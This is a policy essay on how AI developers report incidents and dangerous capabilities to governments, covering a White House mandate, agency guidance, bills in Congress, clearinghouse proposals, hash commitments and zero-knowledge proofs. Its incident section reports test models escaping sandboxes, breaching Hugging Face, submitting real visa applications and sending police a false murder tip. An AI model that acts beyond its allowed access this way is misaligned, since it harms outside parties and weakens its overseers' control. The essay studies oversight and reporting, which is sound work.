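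Reporting benchmark scores would be the safest of the three remedies, because the scores reveal only that a capability exists and some evidence for it. Giving officials access to the model provides better evidence but creates another copy or connection that a spy could target. It makes sense for officials to start with the scores and ask for access if the scores look alarming.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

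During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations or websites. The best-known case was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

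On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted visa applications on the department's website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

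In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. They criticized the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

The White House responded on October 9 through its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials. (The administration now prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI".) The force said developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Its full statement, printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls the process "not optional" and describes what Anthropic's models had done as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

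Anthropic reported the incident to the government on its own initiative, and the government publicly criticized the company within about a day. It was reasonable for officials to criticize the delay and to expect the company to warn the people affected, and they announced no punishment. But another developer deciding whether to report a similar incident would have noticed the word "fraudulent" and found nothing in the statement that rewarded Anthropic for coming forward.

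### Is the mandate binding?

The force's statement refers to a memorandum of understanding between the president and the frontier developers, but doesn't cite a law that requires companies to report. Courts often can't enforce such agreements. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the rule or punish violations. Congress has not passed a general law on reporting AI incidents.

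The government still has other ways to apply pressure, as it showed in June. Anthropic is the most exposed, because it promised to report malicious activity and the Commerce Department can reimpose the export controls. But a test model filling in the wrong visa form doesn't obviously count as malicious activity.

| Channel | What the developer discloses | Stated consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|
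| Executive Order 14409 | Access to a model before release | None |
| Anthropic's June settlement | Malicious activity | Export controls may return |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | Incidents involving its models | "Will not be tolerated" |
| October guidance from three agencies | Incidents and near-misses | None |

An unwritten threat can deter a company from hiding an incident, but only if the company expects better treatment when it reports. Suppose new export controls would cost a developer $90 million. The developer thinks the government would impose them 10% of the time after an honest report and 20% of the time after discovering a hidden incident. Reporting then has an expected cost of $9 million. If the chance of discovery is 30%, silence has an expected cost of 30% × 20% × $90 million, or $5.4 million. The developer stays silent, even though the government is twice as likely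 to impose controls if it discovers a hidden incident. If the government promised never to use export controls against a developer that reports honestly, the expected cost of reporting would fall to zero, and the developer would report.

That promise would have to come from the people now designing the reporting process, which is meant to cover breaches, hacks and other incidents. The force gave the job to Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, at its first formal meeting in mid-October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has a 120-day deadline, which would fall around February 2027.

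Michael has publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives, so the company has reason to doubt that he will treat its reports neutrally. Andrew Ferguson, another of the force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies. NIST, which isn't a regulator, could receive the reports and pass on only what other agencies need, as NASA does in aviation.

### What the agencies' guidance covers

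On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. CAISI helped write it under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

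The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's policies or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near-miss must have created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

These definitions are much broader than those in the state laws, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both look like control incidents. If a model had found the live visa form but a filter had stopped it from submitting anything, that would probably be a near-miss. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for reporting both kinds of event to the three agencies. Enough reports could reveal which safeguards fail repeatedly.

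Dangerous capabilities mostly fall outside the definitions. If a developer asks a model to design a cyberattack in a test and it succeeds, the model has done what it was told. The definitions also exclude jailbreaks, because someone instructed the model to misbehave. The problem that led to the Fable 5 order would therefore not be a control incident. The force's process may cover jailbreaks, but officials haven't announced a channel for reporting that a model is simply very capable.

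Confidentiality is a weak point. Hoefer observes that a candid report may explain what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Voluntary guidance can't solve this, because agencies can't create immunity or a legal privilege by recommending good practices. The 2015 cybersecurity act might protect a report about a model that broke into a company's servers, since that is an attack on a computer system, but it would be harder to apply to a report about a false murder tip.

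### When the clock starts

The Philadelphia case also shows why the meaning of "immediately" matters. About two months passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, and then perhaps two weeks before the police heard about it. If the duty to report starts when a company discovers an incident, only the two weeks count, and a company can avoid the duty by not looking for incidents. If the duty starts when the incident happens, a company can break the rule before it knows about the incident.

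A sensible rule, like the FAA's for pilots, would start the reporting period when a company with reasonable monitoring should have noticed the problem. The guidance could help define reasonable monitoring. It recommends that companies watch for unexpected activity, keep evidence and test their monitors, and it warns against relying only on other AI systems to supervise the models. Chris Painter, who leads the testing organization METR, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this supervision because there are too many records for people to read.

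The guidance also encourages companies to bring in independent auditors, who could find incidents that a developer has missed. More advice may follow, as NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing, evidence collection and better preparation by developers among the areas for future work.

### Proposals in Congress

On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress to make several of these practices mandatory. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company wanted clear incident-reporting rules, monitoring for misaligned behavior, independent assessment, and prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Stanciuc cautions that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. Still, the notice requirement would improve on the state laws because it would apply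 even when no harm occurred. None of the requests she lists would protect the company that sends the notice.

Anthropic said in its statement on the Fable 5 order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A developer that reported an alarming finding would still face consequences under such a process, but it could estimate them before reporting, which nobody could have done in June.

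Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They would affect a developer's decision to report in different ways:

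- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer might therefore find it hard to predict whether a given test result would lead the regulator to block its model.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Permission to sell the model would be a strong reward for cooperating, as funding is in biosecurity review, but it would matter less to a developer that planned to keep the model internal.
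- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act's two measures have opposite effects on a developer's incentive to report. Liability makes an honest report more expensive, because the victim learns from it whom to sue. But with evaluators inside the company, the damage is more likely to be traced to the developer anyway, so it gains less by staying silent. Suppose a model causes $40 million of damage that nobody has traced to its developer. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the developer saves an average of $36 million by staying silent. If evaluators raise the chance to 90%, it saves only $4 million.

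By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a modest discount for reporting would be enough with evaluators in place, but would probably be too small to matter without them. For example, the act could exempt a developer that reported promptly from punitive damages but still make it pay for the actual harm. Victims would still receive compensation, and the developer would have a reason to tell them what had happened. Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it.

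## Proposals for reporting AI capabilities without revealing the method

None of the channels that the US government opened in 2026 has an obvious place to report that a model is simply very capable. O'Brien and colleagues designed a channel for such reports two years earlier. They adapted it from coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities and wanted it to give defenders as much time as possible before news of a capability got out.

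### Who reports, and when

Under the scheme, finders discover a capability, a coordinator receives and ranks their reports, and defenders act on them. The finder would usually be the developer, but outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators could report too. The coordinator would be a clearinghouse, preferably inside the government.

O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require reports from developers of the most capable models and to set deadlines for them. They cite as precedents a 72-hour limit for reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure and a one-hour limit for federal agencies. But they don't say which test result would trigger the deadline, which is the hardest part to define. They leave that to a standard that NIST or another body would write with the developers.

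Several experts interviewed also warned against requiring reports only after sudden leaps in capability. Suppose a rule required a report whenever a new model scored at least ten points higher than the previous one on a biology test. If each new model gained four points, ten models could take the score from 40% to 80% without triggering a report. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, though someone has to choose it.

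O'Brien and colleagues consider four possible hosts for the clearinghouse: the Commerce Department's export control bureau, its AI Safety Institute (the forerunner of CAISI), CISA and the Energy Department. The institute belonged to NIST, which isn't a regulator, so companies might have feared it less. They estimate that the clearinghouse would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That range looks reasonable, since ten companies testing five capabilities every quarter would produce 200 results a year.

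In return, the clearinghouse would work with Congress and the White House to protect companies that share test results from regulatory liability, leaked trade secrets and damage to their reputations. The government can promise protection from liability by law, but preventing leaks and reputational damage depends on whether it can keep the information secret.

### How the clearinghouse would rank reports

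O'Brien and colleagues borrow their ranking method from a system that Carnegie Mellon developed and CISA uses for software flaws. It sorts flaws by what the reader should do about them, with labels such as "track", "attend" and "act". The label depends on factors such as the flaw's technical impact, whether attackers could automate its use, and how much it could harm the public. O'Brien and colleagues prefer this to the common severity score out of ten, because that score may not reflect how widespread a flaw is.

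A version for AI capabilities would need clear definitions. Otherwise, one official might take "high" to mean about ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more.

The clearinghouse would then pass each serious report to a working group on that type of danger, led by an agency that knows the subject. CISA could lead on cyberattacks and the Energy Department on nuclear weapons. No agency is an obvious choice to lead on models that evade human control, so the clearinghouse might have to handle those reports itself. Reports of threats to hundreds of lives or more would go to the president and the National Security Council.

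### Following one finding

Suppose a developer tests a half-trained model and finds that volunteers with no laboratory experience can use its advice to complete several steps toward growing a dangerous virus. The report might travel like this:

1. The developer tightens security around the model and sends the clearinghouse a short report with the type of danger, the test and the main result.
2. The clearinghouse confirms that the finding is biological, marks it "act" and alerts the Department of Health and Human Services, which leads the working group.
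3. Government testers repeat the key tests on the model.
4. The department briefs the National Security Council and warns the companies that make custom DNA.
5. Officials order tests of other models trained at a similar scale, and DNA companies tighten their screening.

O'Brien and colleagues say the clearinghouse should take in only the minimum it needs to sort reports. Applying that principle to everyone in this example gives roughly the following division:

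| Recipient | Existence | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Yes | Summary | No |
| Government testers | Yes | Full results and access to the model | Partly, because the model's answers contain hazardous advice |
| Health department | Yes | Summary of both sets of tests | No |
| National Security Council | Yes | Short summary | No |
| DNA companies | Yes | No | Only which orders to watch for |
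| Other developers | Yes | Type of test and score | No |

The paper is less careful about the working groups, suggesting that the clearinghouse could send reports to a whole group at once, for example through a mailing list or something more secure. This would save time, but if each of 20 members had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%, compared with about 6% for three recipients. It would be safer to tell the whole group that the capability exists and give the evidence only to those who have to check it.

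Early warning also helps only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. In a cyber scenario in the paper, an adversary builds an equally capable model a year after the report. By then, American agencies have used the first model to find and patch the worst flaws. A year now looks optimistic, because the Frontier Model Forum estimates that foreign models catch up in four to six months.

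### Different details for different readers

Kolt and colleagues propose differential disclosure, in which developers give different information to different recipients rather than releasing it in stages over time. Independent experts would see roughly what rival developers see and would advise the government on what to ask for. In biology, only the government would receive the list of biological training data and the techniques used to strengthen the model's biological skills. Rivals and experts would learn whether the model could, for instance, explain how to obtain a controlled pathogen, and what safeguards the developer had added. A developer might also tell only some government agencies about a dangerous capability.

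Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. This rule prevents free-riding, but it also excludes firms that refuse to take part, and those firms may need a warning most. Rivals could receive some reports without the developer's name, while the government would always know it. Kolt and colleagues concede that the choice of tests could still reveal the developer's identity.

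They also propose a safe harbor from legal liability arising from taking part, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They don't settle whether a victim could still sue over the dangerous model itself, a question that would matter a great deal to a developer's lawyers.

Their most unusual idea is that developers would pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith. In the first hypothetical case, reporting cost a firm 30, the protection was worth 20, and the chance of discovery was 10%, so the firm would report only if being caught would cost it more than 100. A deposit of 120 would be enough if the firm forfeited all of it for hiding a finding, and nobody would have to sue to collect the money. But once the firm got half of it back, the remaining 60 would be too little. The scheme would probably need a new deposit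 for each new model, and firms that planned to hide findings could decline to join.

### What exists so far

Both papers built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to send certain test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal law has replaced that requirement.

Government testing has come furthest, through the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and the new classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. Gold Eagle is a working clearinghouse, but it handles software flaws rather than AI capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum lets its members exchange warnings about capabilities, much as Kolt and colleagues suggested, but the government isn't included. California protects some employees who warn officials.

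Other parts remain proposals. None of the American channels described so far has a public scale for ranking capability findings, a standing group of defenders for each type of danger, or refundable deposits. None clearly protects a developer from liability for reporting a biological capability. Most of what would make reporting worthwhile for the developer is therefore missing.

### Committing to a finding with a hash

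Some of the developer's fears concern what the recipient will do with the details, and cryptography can reduce how much the recipient has to be told. The simplest technique is a hash commitment:

1. The developer writes down the finding, including the evidence and the method, and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the document's hash.
3. It publishes the hash, or gives it to a regulator that records the date.
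4. When disclosure is safe, it releases the document.
5. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The random number prevents guessing. If the document contained only a standard sentence giving a test score between 0 and 100, a rival could hash all 101 possible sentences and see which one matched.

Anthropic used this technique when it announced Mythos Preview on April 7. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes 15 hashes of 56 characters each. Seven are hashes of written reports and eight are hashes of proofs of concept, for flaws in products such as web browsers, smartphones and cryptography software. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, so the deadline for a flaw reported on April 7 was August 20. As of July, Anthropic had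 not replaced any of the hashes with the documents.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves little. It shows that Anthropic had certain files at the time, but the files "could be empty", so readers have to take the claim on trust until the document comes out.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws uses the same technique and held 7,349 hashes on November 2, according to the company's disclosure dashboard. The ledger also shows a flaw's severity ratings once the maintainers have been told about it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that readers can check an entry by downloading the underlying document from the finding's page and comparing its hash with the one in the ledger. The downloaded document gives the flaw's location, technical details and steps to reproduce it.

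The ledger has two weaknesses that would matter more for capability findings. First, the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. Outsiders can be sure only of the day a hash first appeared in public, so a developer that wanted to prove it had recorded a finding before a leak would need someone else to date the hash.

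Second, Anthropic can withdraw an entry before revealing what it was, for good reasons such as discovering that a flaw was already known. The company leaves the hash in place and marks it as withdrawn. But a dishonest developer could publish hashes of ten conflicting test reports, later reveal whichever one suited it, and withdraw the rest. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to reveal every document eventually, at least to an auditor.

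A hash can make it harder for a developer to lie about what it knew and when, which would help enforce a reporting deadline, but it doesn't help a hospital prepare for an attack.

### Proving a claim without explaining it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, gives a simple example. A program adds two private numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the total, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

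This is possible because each step of a program follows from the one before by fixed rules. Software can turn the whole run into mathematical relationships and produce a short proof that they all hold. The program can do something more useful than addition, such as testing a secret design.

Such a proof would ease Arrow's paradox, the problem that a buyer can't value an idea without hearing it. A developer could show a regulator that a finding was real and negotiate for immunity before explaining how the capability worked.

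In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a result about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the traffic on the web. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a future quantum computer could break this cryptography with fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of such a machine), nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The attack would take about nine minutes after a user revealed a public key.

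Google's team had published the full details of similar work before, but it withheld the details this time because replacing the vulnerable cryptography will take years. But it also worried that an unsupported claim would look unscientific and could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other researchers to use the same approach.

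The statement that Google proved is narrow. It says that the company has a circuit (a sequence of operations) of a stated size that correctly adds points on a particular elliptic curve for most inputs. This addition is the most demanding part of the attack. Google proceeded as follows:

1. It wrote a public program that runs a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the operations.
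2. It generated the inputs from the circuit itself, which made it hard to choose easy ones.
3. It published a hash of the circuit and a proof that the program had accepted it.

A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of passing every test. One that failed on one input in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time, but the attack can tolerate errors that rare. The estimate of the computing resources needed for the full attack comes from published reasoning about how many such additions it requires, not from the proof.

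Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their statement also revealed two facts about their approach, which they thought would surprise nobody.

### A forged proof and a short-lived secret

Within weeks, Trail of Bits used two bugs in Google's program to forge a proof that appeared to beat Google's. One bug let a circuit perform the most resource-intensive kind of operation without adding it to the count. The other let a circuit erase data in a way that a real quantum computer can't. The forged proof was for a circuit with half as many operations as Google's and none of the most resource-intensive kind, and the original checking software accepted it.

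Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. But the forgery shows that a reader of such a proof trusts the programmers instead of the scientists. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published its checking program, so regulators have good reason to insist that such programs be public.

The secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that need similar resources on June 1. According to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026), the smaller circuit needs 1,192 logical (error-corrected) qubits, compared with 1,175 for Google's, but about 10% fewer resource-intensive operations.

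Craig Gidney, who had designed Google's circuits, congratulated him in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). Gidney wrote that the team hadn't expected the proofs to survive the year, since one of its own earlier papers explained the main trick. He gave three reasons why such secrets don't last: announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals and governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. He concluded that researchers should "just publish openly".

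Aaronson did not find the secrecy strange, though others in the field did. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he wrote that it reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed and did not publish the answer.

Gidney's conclusion is persuasive for his case, because two months is shorter than an ordinary 90-day software embargo and Google does not aim to replace its vulnerable cryptography until 2029. The conclusion applies less well to AI, where a rival needs enormous computing power as well as the right idea. But a proof would probably still help an AI developer's rivals catch up sooner.

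### What a proof could say about an AI model

A developer would need a claim precise enough for a program to check, such as "we have a model, with this hash, that answers at least 80% of these questions correctly". The program would have to run the model while generating the proof. For a large model, this would take a great deal of computing power, since the software must prove every step of the computation.

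Cyber capabilities are the easiest to state in this form, because a program can check whether an attack works on a simulated target. Babbush and colleagues mention earlier work that demonstrated such proofs on already public software flaws. Biological capabilities are harder, because no program can confirm that a novice grew a virus with a model's help. The developer could at best prove a score on a written test.

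Proof of a high score would show that the model has an ability, but proof of a low score wouldn't show that it lacks one, because the developer may have given it poor instructions or trained it to answer badly. Regulators probably have more to fear from a developer that wrongly calls its model safe than from one that exaggerates the danger.

Both 2026 examples concern computer security. Anthropic's hashes cover flaws and exploits, and Google's proof covers a quantum attack, so neither tests how well these techniques would work for a biological capability or for an AI model's general abilities. When Microsoft's researchers found the gap in DNA screening, they relied on a custodian to vet readers instead of on cryptography. O'Brien and colleagues work through a hypothetical biological case in which someone improves an open-source tool for designing pathogens.

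Neither technique can hide that a capability exists if the developer announces what the hash or proof is about. A developer can privately give a regulator an unlabeled hash, but then nobody else gets a warning.

### Inspection at the developer's site

Officials could also go to the evidence instead of having the developer send it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government place one or more auditors at each frontier developer, with enough access and expertise to oversee its tests and see the results. The government could also test models itself or rely on others, for instance through contractors or regular interviews with employees. Kolt and colleagues point to aviation, where regulators can inspect new aircraft technology thoroughly.

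In the virus example, an inspector could watch the tests on the developer's premises, read the model's answers there, and leave with a short statement saying that the capability exists and how serious it is. The full results and the hazardous answers would stay on the developer's computers. Under the earlier assumptions, showing them to one inspector instead of a 20-member working group would reduce the chance of a leak from 33% to 2%, not counting any risk that already existed at the developer.

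An inspector can also do things that a proof can't, such as asking why the developer left out a test, trying better instructions, or judging whether the volunteers learned anything dangerous. This makes inspection better suited to biology than either cryptographic technique. The inspector could also use cryptography, by recording a hash of the tested model so that officials could later check whether the company had released the same version.

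Inspectors bring their own risks. They remember what they see and may later work for a competitor. If they run secret government tests on the developer's machines, the developer may learn the questions. They also need to be independent of a company they visit every day. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that NIST could do this job, because it isn't a regulator, although developers would be more willing to report to it for that same reason.

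The draft SAFE AI Act would create inspectors of this kind, whereas the auditors that Illinois will require may never test a model themselves.
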